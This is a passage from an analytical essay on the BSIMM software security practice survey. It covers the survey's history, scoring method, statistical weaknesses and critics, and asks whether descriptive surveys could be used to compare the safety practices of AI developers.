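# Surveying what AI developers actually do: descriptive practice surveys as a measure of safety maturity

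## How software security moved from checklists to surveys of practice

A descriptive practice survey records which activities organisations carry out, without prescribing which ones they should. Organisations can compare their own practices with the resulting counts. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) has been such a survey since 2008 for software security, the discipline of building programs that withstand deliberate attack. It started with interviews at nine companies and reached its sixteenth edition in January 2026.

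### Basic terms

An activity, the smallest item a survey counts, is one specific thing that an organisation does or does not do, such as hiring outside specialists to break into its own software. A practice area (BSIMM calls it a "practice") is a group of related activities. For example, the practice area Training includes a general security course for staff and lessons built around past attacks on the company. All three examples come from *Nine Things Everybody Does*, by McGraw, Chess and Migues, who wrote the first edition of BSIMM.

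A maturity model grades how developed an organisation's way of working is, usually on a scale of levels. A well-known example is the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how companies engineer software.

Activities such as security reviews and tests are meant to change outcomes, which can be measured by counting the security bulletins issued after a product's release. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) compared the bulletins Microsoft issued in the year after releasing Windows 2000 with those for Windows Server 2003, its first operating system to go through most of a new security process. Windows Server 2003 had fewer, but they thought it was too early to credit the process conclusively.

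A prescriptive standard lists what an organisation should do. Microsoft's rule that its engineers take security training every year is prescriptive. The finding that all nine companies in the first BSIMM study ran security awareness training is descriptive, because it records what the companies did without judging whether the training was worthwhile.

### Guidance before 2008

By the mid-2000s, companies could find plenty of expert advice on secure software. In *A Software Security Framework*, McGraw and Chess single out 2006, when McGraw's *Software Security* and Microsoft's *The Security Development Lifecycle* both set out what a company should do. Two years later, they knew of more than twenty large corporate programmes. The three leading methods were Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the Touchpoints of the consultancy Cigital, where McGraw worked, and CLASP, a free collection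 of activities from OWASP, a non-profit community for application security.

The SDL attached security tasks to each phase of a product's development. At the start, a central security team gave the product team an adviser. During design, the product team did threat modelling, which meant working out what an attacker might want from each component and how the attacker could reach it. Programmers then followed coding standards, ran scanning tools over their code, reviewed it by hand and used "fuzzing", feeding a program malformed input to make it fail. Another round of review and testing followed once the product was functionally complete. The central team conducted a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished, and after release the company dealt with reports of new vulnerabilities. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that the SDL was becoming mandatory for any Microsoft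 software that handled personal data, ran inside organisations or connected to a network.

Other companies could copy the list, but not easily. The SDL documented one firm's process, and Microsoft (2012) left its proprietary internal technologies out of the version it published. Cornell and Chandra (2010), in *Software Assurance Maturity Model*, judged the SDL heavyweight and suited to large software vendors, Touchpoints too high-level to execute, and CLASP a big collection with no order of priority. They were promoting a rival model, which is a reason to give their criticism less weight, but Bird (2009), in *OpenSAMM shows a way*, had already described similar problems at a company that adopted Touchpoints in 2006. To get practical value from them, the company had to either work out the details alone or pay Cigital, whose consulting suited firms with larger budgets.

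Better-written guidance would not have solved the separate problem of comparing one company's programme with another's. None of the three methods included figures on who did what, so a company could work through an entire list and still not know whether its effort was typical, unusually large or unusually small. Jacob West, who was building security tools at the time and later joined the BSIMM team, recalls in McGraw, Migues and West, *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, that the only way to gauge a programme was to compare it with programmes elsewhere. Published guidance such as the SDL was too closely tied to its maker's way of developing software to be used for that comparison, and the small groups of practitioners who shared their experience were hard to join.

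Certification had not filled the gap either. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, allowed a separate "protection profile" for each kind of product. In an interview published as Sobel and McGraw (2010), McGraw complained that every vendor had wanted its own profile, until the scheme no longer measured anything in common.

A partial exception was the SDL Optimization Model, a self-assessment tool that Microsoft announced in September 2008. Steve Lipner, who ran the company's security engineering strategy, said in Microsoft's *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008) that firms using it would understand how they compared with industry norms. But the tool did not amount to a count of what other firms did, because firms were to score themselves and its purpose was to help them adopt Microsoft's process.

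### Nine interviews and two models

McGraw, then Cigital's chief technology officer, set out to collect the missing data in the autumn of 2008 with Sammy Migues, also of Cigital, and Brian Chess, chief scientist of the security tools maker Fortify Software. They first drew up a framework of twelve practice areas from their own knowledge of the field. Then they interviewed the executives in charge of nine software security programmes: four in financial services, three at software vendors and two at technology firms. They chose the nine they considered most advanced, so the study described the leaders rather than a representative sample of the industry. McGraw and colleagues put the pool they chose from at 24 programmes, the press release in Dark Reading (2009) at 25, and Redmond Channel Partner's *First Data-Based Security Maturity Model Released* at 35.

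Each of the three took separate notes at every interview. They merged the notes into a list of activities for each practice area, 110 in all, and counted how many of the nine firms carried out each activity. Only nine activities were common to all nine firms, among them awareness training and outside penetration testing (the attempted break-ins mentioned above). In four practice areas, including Code Review, no activity was common to every firm in the first count. Each firm then checked its scorecard, which listed the activities observed there. Cigital and Fortify published BSIMM in March 2009.

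Seven of the nine companies agreed to be named: Adobe, EMC, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Wells Fargo and the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation. Lipner told Redmond Channel Partner that Microsoft did virtually all of the activities in BSIMM, but that the SDL covered only about three-quarters of them. Other internal policies covered the rest. If that is right, someone who knew only the SDL would have missed a good part of what Microsoft did.

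A second model came out in the same month. Pravir Chandra, who had developed CLASP and then worked as a consultant at Cigital, released version 1.0 of the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM, at first OpenSAMM), after a test version in August 2008. Fortify also paid for the early work on SAMM, and Bird, a former client of Chandra's at Cigital, wrote that BSIMM had developed out of an initial collaboration between Chandra and McGraw under Fortify's sponsorship. OWASP SAMM goes further in a 2024 mapping of the two models, describing both as based on Chandra's OpenSAMM. McGraw and colleagues, in their own history of BSIMM, credit their knowledge of the field and the nine interviews. The two models have a similar structure, with three levels each and, originally, twelve practice areas in four groups of three.

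SAMM and BSIMM differed over what a maturity model is for. Chandra argued that guidance "must be prescriptive", with enough detail for people who are not security specialists. A SAMM level therefore grades how well an organisation does something, from ad hoc work at level 1 to mastery at scale at level 3. OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* explains that BSIMM's levels came to reflect only how often assessors observe an activity, with common activities at level 1 and rare ones at level 3.

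Both choices had drawbacks. SAMM is an open model that any firm can use to assess itself, and Bird, who wanted something suited to a small company, thought on a first review that it seemed more pragmatic than BSIMM. But in 2020, eleven years after SAMM's release, the project was still working on a data set that would let firms compare their results. BSIMM had 130 firms to compare against by then, but a firm that wanted the comparison had to buy an assessment from Synopsys, which controlled the study at the time.

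### McGraw's case for data first

McGraw set out the general argument in January 2010 in the InformIT column *Cargo Cult Computer Security*. The title comes from a 1974 address by the physicist Richard Feynman, who used "cargo cult science" for work that looks like research but lacks its honesty. McGraw thought the label fit much of computer security, a young field that had relied on advocacy and in which "because I said so" often passed for an argument.

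McGraw wrote that computer scientists usually build a model first and look for supporting data afterwards, if at all. Even a silly model will have a proponent or two who report that it works, so nobody can use such reports to tell a good model from a bad one. McGraw wanted researchers to gather data first, build a model that explains the data, then keep gathering and look for facts that would disprove the model. He accepted a prescriptive model if it had become prescriptive over time, through enough observation and testing.

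He compared this to a trip to the jungle. An observer sees a monkey eating a banana, sees the same thing in thirty jungles, and reports that "monkeys eat bananas". The observer does not say that monkeys should eat only yellow bananas or that they should not run with one. BSIMM also includes a count for each activity, so that readers can tell a common activity from one seen only once.

With data from thirty firms, McGraw could compare a large credit card company with eleven other financial firms and show it where it differed. He argued that this was a better guide to strategy than an expert's opinion. He called such experts "witch doctors" and counted himself among the first of them.

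McGraw and Chess published the twelve practice areas in October 2008, before the interviews, so the survey was not entirely descriptive. The activities came from observation, but experts had already chosen the headings they were grouped under. This was probably unavoidable, since interviewers need some idea of what to ask about.

McGraw also acknowledged, in Sobel and McGraw, that nobody can measure the security of software directly and that BSIMM had to "retreat" to activities as a "second-order metric". He believed that the activities lead to better software, but said the study had no direct way to measure how effective any one of them was. Elsewhere in the same interview, he said that he and his co-authors now knew with some confidence what works, which is a stronger claim than counting activities can support.

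### From nine firms to 111

The study grew quickly in its first decade and then levelled off.

| Edition | Year | Firms | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM | 2009 | 9 | 110 |
| BSIMM2 | 2010 | 30 | 109 |
| BSIMM4 | 2012 | 51 | 111 |
| BSIMM9 | 2018 | 120 | 116 |
| BSIMM16 | 2026 | 111 | 128 |

*BSIMM2* (McGraw, Chess and colleagues) reports that the thirty firms in the second edition already ranged from 40 to 30,000 developers each. New activities entered the list as assessors came across them in the field. *BSIMM Enterprise Security Model Grows with More Real-World Data* (Waters, 2012) reports that the fourth edition was the first to add activities this way, with the addition of simulating a software crisis and automating the detection of malicious code.

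The number of firms can fall from one edition to the next because old measurements drop out. The ninth edition excluded measurements older than 42 months, which left 120 of the 167 firms studied up to then. Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) covered 121 organisations, and the next edition covered 111.

The current edition, BSIMM16, is dated January 2026 (Black Duck, *BSIMM16 Report*, 2026). According to Black Duck's announcement (2026), the 111 organisations have about 223,700 developers working on some 91,200 applications, and for the first time the framework's structure did not change between editions. A separate Black Duck post puts the number of activities at 128. The company also reports that nearly 30% more organisations now produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, and 12% more use risk rankings to decide where they can safely deploy code written by language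 models. Some of these increases may come from firms joining and leaving the study between editions rather than from firms changing what they do.

Black Duck, which sells application security products and services, now owns the study. McGraw, who had no direct part in any edition after the ninth, describes the project in *BSIMM* as "a Black Duck offering in 2026". A consultancy and a toolmaker launched BSIMM, and at every stage the people counting security activities have worked for companies that sell help with them.

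### The same question for AI developers

BSIMM16 covers AI as something that software firms use and have to secure. It does not cover how frontier developers manage the dangers of their own systems. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models among the most capable at the time. Several of them have a safety framework, which is a published policy on how the developer will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models.

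Like Microsoft's SDL, a safety framework is written by one company for its own way of working. Outsiders can learn from it what the company intends to do, but finding out whether staff carry out the policy, what else the company does, and how many competitors do the same requires observation. Software security had guidance of this kind for years before anyone counted what firms were doing. BSIMM observes activities firm by firm and publishes how common each one is. Could the same method be used to compare AI developers?

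## How a BSIMM assessment is carried out and scored

Whether the method could work for AI developers depends partly on what it requires of a firm, which is mostly employees' time. Assessors start with the software security group, the internal team that runs a firm's software security programme. Every participating firm must have one. In BSIMM9 (2018), these groups ranged from one person to 160, with a median of 5.5.

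### Interviews and cost

Later assessments cover a much wider range of employees than the 2008 interviews, which were with executives. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, a 2021 analysis of the BSIMM data by Weir, Migues and colleagues, describes about 20 in-person interviews per assessment. The assessors speak to the head of the software security group and some of its members, then to a sample of employees who implement security in their own jobs and a sample whose work the security process affects. An assessment, including the report to the firm, takes about a month's work for one consultant.

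Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022) explains that assessors interview widely because no single person knows everything about a modern security programme. Talking to developers also lets assessors check the security leader's account. For instance, a leader might describe code review as mandatory when developers know that half the teams skip it. Assessors still depend on what employees tell them, though. Synopsys advises firms that score themselves to also collect data and documents demonstrating each activity.

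In a large firm, assessors also have to decide which part to assess. By 2018, they had assessed one or more business units as well as the central group in 35 cases. Some of these firms received one combined scorecard and others received one per unit, but each firm counts only once in the published figures.

### A yes or no for each activity

For each activity on the list, the assessor records a 1 if the firm carries it out and a 0 if it does not. According to Synopsys, a firm earns credit only if it performs the activity widely enough across the organisation, formally enough to repeat it consistently, and in enough depth to manage the relevant risk. Work by one keen team is therefore not enough, and the assessor has to judge whether the firm's practice meets these criteria.

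The written activity descriptions leave less room for that judgement. To get credit for a bug bounty programme, a firm must pay outside researchers for the vulnerabilities they report, and a short-lived hacking contest does not count. A security policy has to be mandatory and enforced. Some descriptions split what looks like one activity into two. A firm gets credit for having security checkpoints if it sets points in development at which it gathers the information for a go/no-go decision, even if it never stops a project. Enforcing the checkpoints is a separate activity, for which every project must either pass or obtain a formal exception. In 2022, assessors observed checkpoints in 117 of 130 firms but enforcement in only 63, a difference that would not show up in answers to the question "Do you have security checkpoints?" alone.

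Precise wording also helps the many assessors reach the same verdict. Black Duck credits nearly 170 people with helping to gather the data.

A yes-or-no score loses information, because a firm that barely qualifies for an activity gets the same 1 as a firm that does it superbly. Synopsys suggests that firms scoring themselves could use a scale of low, medium and high, or a percentage, but the published counts use only ones and zeros. An assessment also doesn't record when a firm began an activity, only whether it is in place on the day. When Weir and colleagues studied which activities firms adopt first, they could therefore use only the 70 of 211 firms in their data that had been assessed more than once.

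### Domains, practice areas and levels

BSIMM's twelve practice areas fall into four domains.

| Domain | What it covers | Practice areas |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Organising, managing and measuring the programme | Strategy & Metrics; Compliance & Policy; Training |
| Intelligence | Collecting knowledge for use across the firm | Attack Models; Security Features & Design; Standards & Requirements |
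| SSDL Touchpoints (SSDL stands for secure software development lifecycle) | Analysing particular pieces of software and the process of building them | Architecture Analysis; Code Review; Security Testing |
| Deployment | Working with network security and software maintenance | Penetration Testing; Software Environment; Configuration Management & Vulnerability Management |

Each activity in a practice area has a level from 1 to 3. Its label includes the practice area and the level, so CR3.2 is a level 3 activity in Code Review. BSIMM9 had 116 activities: 36 at level 1, 38 at level 2 and 42 at level 3.

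The levels began as a rough guide to difficulty. McGraw, Chess and colleagues, in *Software [In]security*, their 2010 account of the second edition, describe level 1 activities as "straightforward and simple", level 2 as needing more coordination, and level 3 as "rocket science". They had assigned the levels from experience, then checked them against the counts from thirty firms and moved four activities. A firm can take up a level 3 activity without finishing level 1, and no firm is expected to do every activity in BSIMM.

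### Reading FakeFirm's scorecard

After the interviews, the firm receives its scorecard and a comparison with similar organisations. Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a 2025 sales document, also promises a detailed report on the firm's strengths and weaknesses, and a chart for executives and the board.

Real scorecards are confidential, so McGraw and colleagues invented a company called FakeFirm to show readers of BSIMM9 how to use one. FakeFirm carries out 37 of the 116 activities, slightly above the average of 34.0 for the 120 real firms, whose totals ran from 5 to 79.

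The full scorecard lists all 116 activities, with the number of real firms in which assessors observed each one and a 1 if FakeFirm does it. The table below condenses this to one row per practice area. The average firm's figure for each area is the sum of the published counts divided by 120. The last column gives FakeFirm's "high-water mark", the highest level at which it has at least one activity.

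| Practice area | Most common activity | Firms doing it (of 120) | FakeFirm does it? | FakeFirm's activities | Average firm's activities | FakeFirm's high-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy & Metrics | Set checkpoints and gather information for them | 101 | Yes | 3 of 11 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Compliance & Policy | Identify obligations over personal data | 101 | No | 3 of 11 | 4.1 | 2 |
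| Training | Provide awareness training | 80 | Yes | 3 of 12 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Attack Models | Classify and inventory data | 75 | No | 4 of 10 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Security Features & Design | Build and publish security features | 95 | No | 1 of 7 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Standards & Requirements | Create a security portal | 78 | No | 4 of 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Architecture Analysis | Review security features | 101 | Yes | 4 of 9 | 2.1 | 2 |
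| Code Review | Have the security group review code ad hoc | 82 | Yes | 4 of 11 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Security Testing | Test with extreme and boundary values | 100 | Yes | 3 of 9 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Penetration Testing | Hire outside penetration testers | 105 | Yes | 4 of 7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Software Environment | Put basic host and network security in place | 104 | Yes | 2 of 10 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Configuration Management & Vulnerability Management | Report defects found in operation back to developers | 102 | No | 2 of 9 | 3.9 | 2 |

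FakeFirm does the most common activity in seven practice areas and lacks it in five. McGraw and colleagues say it should take time to work out whether the five missing activities are necessary or useful. For example, 101 of the 120 firms identify their obligations over personal data and FakeFirm does not. The count alone doesn't show whether this is a serious oversight or FakeFirm handles hardly any personal data, but it is a good reason to check.

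A high total in a practice area can hide the lack of a common activity. In the row for Attack Models, the practice area concerned with likely attackers and their methods, FakeFirm has four activities, about twice the average. Three of them are unusual: writing up attack patterns for specific technologies (10 firms), keeping a list of the most important possible attacks (16) and circulating stories of past attacks (14). Yet FakeFirm has no scheme for classifying its data, which 75 firms have.

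### What the high-water mark hides

To compare groups of firms on a single chart, McGraw and colleagues took each firm's high-water mark in each practice area, counting 0 if it had no activities there, and averaged the marks across each group. They plotted the resulting twelve numbers, each between 0 and 3, on the spokes of a wheel. They considered the chart good enough for a "low-resolution feel for maturity".

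The resolution is very low indeed. FakeFirm gets the maximum of 3 for Code Review because of one activity, CR3.2, which involves combining the results of different security testing tools. Only 4 of the 120 firms did this. Its other three Code Review activities are all at level 1. Compare it with two more invented firms:

| Firm | Code Review activities observed | Number (of 11) | Share | High-water mark |
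|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeFirm | Three at level 1, one at level 3 | 4 | 36% | 3 |
| Firm A | All of them | 11 | 100% | 3 |
| Firm B | All four at level 1, all three at level 2 | 7 | 64% | 2 |

FakeFirm and Firm A have the same mark, although Firm A does nearly three times as much. Firm B also does more than FakeFirm but has a lower mark.

Across the whole model, the distortion could be much larger. A firm with one level 3 activity in each of the 12 practice areas would score 3 everywhere with only 12 activities. A firm with all 36 level 1 activities and all 38 level 2 activities would score 2 everywhere, even though its total of 74 is close to the highest in the real data. Real firms are unlikely to look like either of these, but FakeFirm's Code Review score shows that the distortion also occurs in less extreme cases.

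By 2022, Synopsys had changed the chart to use the percentage of activities observed in each practice area. On that measure, FakeFirm gets 36% for Code Review and Firm B gets 64%, which seems to reflect more fairly how much each firm does. But the percentage gives an easy activity the same weight as a hard one.

### How activities enter, move and leave

When assessors find work that the list does not seem to cover, the BSIMM team decides whether it is new or a variation on an existing activity. If it is new, the team adds it at level 3 with a count of zero, because nobody yet knows how common it is. Between 2008 and 2022 the team added 16 activities and removed one, a Code Review activity, in the second edition.

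An activity can stay on the list even when no assessed firm does it. One Architecture Analysis activity, turning the results of design reviews into standard patterns, was not observed in the seventh or eighth edition but reappeared at two firms in the ninth.

The team moves activities between levels far more often than it adds or removes them. It looks for activities whose counts are out of line with others at the same level, and favours moves that reduce the spread (standard deviation) within levels. It also considers whether a count is rising or falling. In BSIMM9, for example, the level 1 Training activities had counts of 80, 47, 34 and 26. The lowest count, for training material based on the company's own history, was much closer to those of the two level 2 activities, 21 and 23. The team considered moving this activity to level 2 but did not do so until the next edition. A moved activity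 gets a new label so that readers do not confuse the two positions.

Because of these moves, a high level now partly means that an activity is rare, although Synopsys adds that level 3 activities are "usually more difficult". An activity may be rare because it is hard or new, or because firms have given it up.

Secure coding standards, which are rules for writing safe code, are an example of an activity that firms gave up. Assessors observed their use in 40% of firms in the fifth edition, 29% in the sixth and only 8% in the ninth. Over that period the activity moved from level 1 to level 2 and then to level 3, although it had not become harder to do. If a firm had used coding standards throughout and had done nothing else above level 1 in that practice area, its high-water mark would have risen from 1 to 3 without any change in what it did. McGraw and colleagues acknowledged that a handful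 of activities had climbed the levels "for all the wrong reasons".

Security controls for cloud computing moved in the opposite direction. The team added them in BSIMM9 at level 3, with a count of zero. The count rose to 9 in the next edition, then to 36, 59 and 79, and by 2022 this was the first activity to have moved from level 3 to level 1. The mark of a firm that had adopted cloud controls early could have fallen as other firms adopted them.

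This makes the levels a poor guide to a firm's progress over time. The underlying list of ones and zeros is more reliable, because it changes only when assessors judge the firm differently or the team changes the list itself.

### Why old assessments drop out

Firms change, so an assessment from several years ago may no longer describe them accurately. McGraw, Migues and West report in *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 8* that they began excluding measurements older than 48 months in the fifth edition and cut the limit to 42 months in the sixth. The rule removed 5 firms in the fifth edition and 21 in the sixth. For BSIMM9, 11 firms dropped out and 22 joined, which raised the total from 109 to 120. Firms that drop out can return by being assessed again, and 14 had done so by 2022.

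Even with the limit, an edition can include data that is three and a half years old, and in 2022 only 44 of the 130 firms had been assessed in the previous twelve months. The age of the data matters most for new activities, because firms assessed before an activity joined the list presumably cannot get credit for it until their next assessment, yet they still count in the total. Early counts for new activities are therefore probably too low, and part of the rapid rise in cloud controls may come from reassessing firms that already had them.

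### What is published and what is held back

The BSIMM team keeps each firm's scorecard confidential. The most detailed figures it publishes are the number of firms that perform each activity, such as the 4 out of 120 that combined their testing results. It also publishes these counts by industry when an industry has enough firms to guarantee anonymity. The smallest industries with separate counts in BSIMM9 were insurance and retail, with ten firms each. Telecommunications and energy had fewer participants and were not reported separately.

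The reports name the firms that agree to be named, as 70 of the 120 did in BSIMM9, but do not show how each one scored. A firm is free to reveal more about itself, and Synopsys suggests using the scorecard to explain a security programme to customers and regulators.

Outside researchers cannot download even the anonymised data. Weir and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see the anonymised spreadsheet they worked from because, they explain, the published lists of participants might let someone work out which record belongs to which company. As a result, outsiders can check the team's arithmetic on the published counts, but not whether an assessor was right to give a particular firm a 1.

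## What the software surveys showed and what their critics say

The 2021 analysis by Weir and colleagues is the closest outsiders have come to the individual scorecards. Charles Weir and Laurie Williams are academics, but their co-authors, Sammy Migues and Mike Ware, worked at Synopsys and helped run BSIMM, so the analysis is only half independent. It still improves on the annual reports by following firms from one assessment to the next.

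### Patterns in 322 assessments

The data covered 322 assessments, made between 2008 and April 2020, of 211 companies with about 675,000 developers in total. The analysis included only the 43 activities done by development teams, out of the 121 then in BSIMM. Of these, 16 prevent vulnerabilities from getting into a product, 20 detect vulnerabilities already in it, and seven respond to vulnerabilities found after release.

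Anyone who searches 12 years of data on 43 activities for long enough will find a pattern that arose by chance. To guard against this, the team wrote down five hypotheses, tested the analysis on a scrambled copy of the data, and set a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. These precautions were sensible, although two of the four researchers had been collecting the data for years and presumably had some idea of what was in it.

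Security practice changes quickly, so the team used only assessments since 2015 to find the most common activities. Twelve of the 43 activities appeared in more than half of them.

| Activity | Purpose | Share of assessments since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Put basic host and network security in place | Prevention | 89% |
| Hire outside penetration testers | Detection | 86% |
| Review security features | Detection | 84% |
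| Test with extreme and boundary values | Detection | 80% |
| Report defects found in operation back to developers | Response | 78% |
| Send penetration test results to the defect tracking system | Response | 73% |
| Track defects found in operation until someone fixes them | Response | 73% |
| Use automated tools alongside manual code review | Detection | 72% |
| Turn compliance obligations into software requirements | Prevention | 70% |
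| Be able to change code in an emergency | Response | 69% |
| Base tests on security requirements and features | Detection | 67% |
| Use penetration testing tools internally | Detection | 65% |

The next activity, keeping an inventory of applications in operation, was much less common, at 47%. Firms also tended to have the 12 common activities together, with 92% of assessments finding at least six of them.

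The team used the 70 firms with more than one assessment to work out which activities firms adopt first. For each pair of consecutive assessments, they calculated what share of each kind of activity in the later one was new. A high share suggests that firms adopt that kind of activity late. On average, the share was 29 percentage points lower for the 12 common activities than for the rest, and 9 points lower for detection than for prevention. There was no clear difference between detection and response.

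The 29-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because this measure favours common activities. If firms picked up and dropped activities at random, an activity that 80% of firms have at any time would be new in only 20% of the later assessments that found it, compared with 80% for an activity that 20% of firms have. The common activity would look "early" even though firms followed no order. It is plausible that firms start with the 12, but this test doesn't show it very convincingly.

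The team had also expected adoption to grow steadily from 2008 to 2020, but the average firm's share of activities drifted slightly downwards until 2015, with large swings from year to year, and then rose. By the final year, firms carried out about twice as many prevention activities as in 2015 and about 30% more detection activities. Weir and colleagues suggest that the early participants were a very mixed group, and that regulation and growing threats later pushed firms in the same direction. They chose the tests for the rise after 2015 after seeing the data, and they call the result indicative.

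Part of the increase may also come from changes to the list. Security controls for cloud computing, one of the 16 prevention activities, were added to BSIMM only in 2018, so no firm could have received credit for them in 2015.

Firms also gave up activities. Those that most often disappeared between assessments were publishing security installation guides (19%), basing tests on security requirements (17%), using secure coding standards (16%), giving penetration testers full information about an application (15%) and making code review mandatory (13%). The team attributes this to developers taking over security work, which reduced the need for a central group to police them. That explanation fits three of the five, but basing tests on security requirements is one of the 12 most common activities, and mandatory code review is also among the five that firms most often took up (20%). Some of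 these changes could be disagreement between assessors, because a borderline case scored 1 in one assessment and 0 in the next looks the same as an activity the firm has dropped.

### Would another assessor give the same score?

Kevin Wall raised this problem in early 2010, in reply to McGraw's cargo cult column. Wall had led a small application security team at a large telecoms company for 11 years. He expected different interviewers, questioning different employees of the same firm, to get different results. He was willing to bet that even members of his own team, who had worked together for about eight years, would disagree on a significant number of the questions.

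McGraw conceded that the measurement technique was not foolproof, and said that BSIMM was more scientific than methods such as SAMM only in that it used real data. But he thought Wall had not read the full BSIMM document, which described how the team collected its data.

A description of the method doesn't show whether it is repeatable, though. The direct test would be for two teams to assess the same firm separately and compare their scorecards. In 2010, McGraw, Chess and colleagues, in *Software [In]security*, pointed instead to the overall scores of the thirty firms in the second edition, which formed a neat bell curve, as a sign that the scoring had been "very consistent". But the overall scores would have formed a bell curve even if the assessors had tossed a coin for every activity, so the curve isn't evidence of consistency.

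The 2021 analysis gives a rough idea of how much two experts can disagree. Two of its authors separately sorted the written activity descriptions into categories, such as work that developers do and work that they don't. Their agreement was only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed their differences, agreed on rules for the difficult cases and tried again, reaching 0.89. Both were reading the same text, which is easier than interviewing 20 people and judging what a firm really does, but the improvement suggests that clear rules can remove much of the disagreement.

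Wall also asked how the team avoided unintentional bias, for instance whether it chose interviewees at random. McGraw again referred him to the document. Assessors work with the firm's own software security group, so the group being assessed may well have some influence over whom they meet.

Wall's most demanding objection was that a comparison between two companies is worthless unless it leads to accurate predictions. He challenged the BSIMM team to publish some for others to test. McGraw disagreed, because people who ran large security programmes were eager to compare themselves with their peers. Their interest doesn't show that the comparisons predicted anything. Still, Wall's standard seems too strict for a purely descriptive study. A finding such as "Assessors observed this activity in 80 of 120 firms" can be accurate and useful without predicting anything. But he was right to demand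 predictions from anyone who also claims that the activities work.

### Who takes part

Other critics doubted that the findings applied to them. The research firm Securosis published the best-known complaint, *BSIMM meets Joe the Programmer*, in January 2011. Its analyst liked the data but had rarely worked with firms as well funded as those in the study. The programmers he spoke to wanted to know which two activities they needed most from a short list that included design review, code review and penetration testing. A list of 30 or 60 activities did not help them, and he thought the process would overwhelm small firms.

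Readers of Securosis took the argument further in the comments. A development manager at a small company had started a BSIMM analysis but abandoned it because it had too many questions he could not answer meaningfully. Another reader, who preferred SAMM, wrote that BSIMM was "more of a survey" than a maturity model. A defender of BSIMM more or less agreed, comparing it to a colour chart held up to paintings to record which colours the artists used. He wrote that a perfect score is whatever set of activities makes sense for the business.

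This is a good answer to the charge that BSIMM is too heavy for small firms, but it makes ranking firms by their totals difficult. If the right set of activities depends on the business, a firm with 60 activities is not necessarily better than a firm with 30. Yet McGraw (2016), in *Four Software Security Findings*, compared the "top 11" of 78 firms with the "bottom 11" by activity count and concluded that the less mature firms had plenty to learn. On average, the top firms had 10,000 developers and 6.8 years of software security work, while the bottom firms had 600 developers and 1.25 years. He listed nine activities found in the top group and absent from the bottom group, including publishing security data internally and creating a security portal, but a firm with 10,000 developers may simply need these more.

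The participants also chose to take part and paid to do so. Half of the companies in the 2021 analysis had at least 800 developers, and 79% were based in America. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that all the companies were willing to spend money and considerable effort on an assessment, and see no justification for extending the conclusions beyond medium-sized and large firms with a software security group. The published adoption rates are therefore probably higher than those of the software industry as a whole. This matters less to customers who want a comparison with similar firms, as most do, such as a large bank comparing itself with other large banks that take security seriously.

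Outsiders cannot verify the calculations either, as the 2021 paper also concedes. But anyone can reuse the list of activities. Martin Jaatun and colleagues used it to study 20 Norwegian organisations, which they found were strongest in compliance and policy. Independent studies like this can show whether the method works when other researchers use it.

### Are banks and software vendors really the same?

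BSIMM's most ambitious early statistical claim was that firms in different industries do much the same things. McGraw and his co-authors tested it on the second edition's data by comparing 12 financial firms with seven software vendors. For each of the 109 activities, they calculated the share of firms in each group that carried it out. They then used a t-test, which assesses whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily produce. At the 95% confidence level, they could not reject the hypothesis that the two shares were equal for 100 of the activities. They restated this as the two industries applying "the same level of effort" to those activities, and concluded that there are "no special snowflakes".

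But failing to find a difference is not the same as finding that there is none, especially with so few firms. Suppose that nine of the 12 financial firms (75%) carried out some activity, against two of the seven vendors (29%). Most people would call that a large difference. The calculation goes as follows:

- The difference between the shares is 0.750 − 0.286 = 0.464.
- The standard error of the difference, using the pooled variance of the two groups, is about 0.221.
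- The test statistic is t = 0.464 / 0.221 ≈ 2.10.
- With 12 + 7 − 2 = 17 degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 2.11 to be significant.

The result falls just short of statistical significance, so this activity would count as one of the 100 with "the same level of effort". The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly zero to 93 percentage points. Even if the true shares in the two industries were 75% and 29%, a test on samples of this size would miss the difference slightly more than half the time.

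The differences found in nine activities are not very solid either. At the 95% level, 109 tests would produce about five false positives even if the two industries were identical. The data are therefore consistent with banks and vendors being very similar or very different.

To show that the two groups were similar, the team could have decided in advance which differences were too small to matter, such as those under 10 percentage points, and then checked whether the confidence interval stayed within that range. With only 12 firms in one group and seven in the other, this test would have been almost impossible to pass for most activities. If about half of each group does something, the interval extends roughly 50 points in either direction.

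By 2016, McGraw was using the snowflake line to make a more modest and more believable claim, that his team had never come across a firm it could not measure. But a firm that gives up halfway, like the small company whose manager commented on the Securosis post, never appears in the data.

### Do firms that do more have better outcomes?

These findings all concern what firms do. Software buyers, and anyone deciding whether to copy the method, have more need to know whether firms that do more of the activities suffer fewer breaches or ship fewer vulnerabilities. In 2010 the BSIMM team said it intended to tackle the "hard problem" of measuring how effective the activities were. Six years later, McGraw wrote that "we know what to do for software security", but the evidence in his article was still activity counts and the size and age of the firms' programmes.

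Evidence on outcomes therefore has to come from other research. None of the studies below used BSIMM scores, and most looked at how organisations protect their own networks, which is not quite the same as building secure software.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied hospitals' spending on security products such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. They distinguished proactive investments, made before a hospital has had a breach, from reactive ones, made in response to a breach. Johnson's summary for Vanderbilt University, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, gives the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years.

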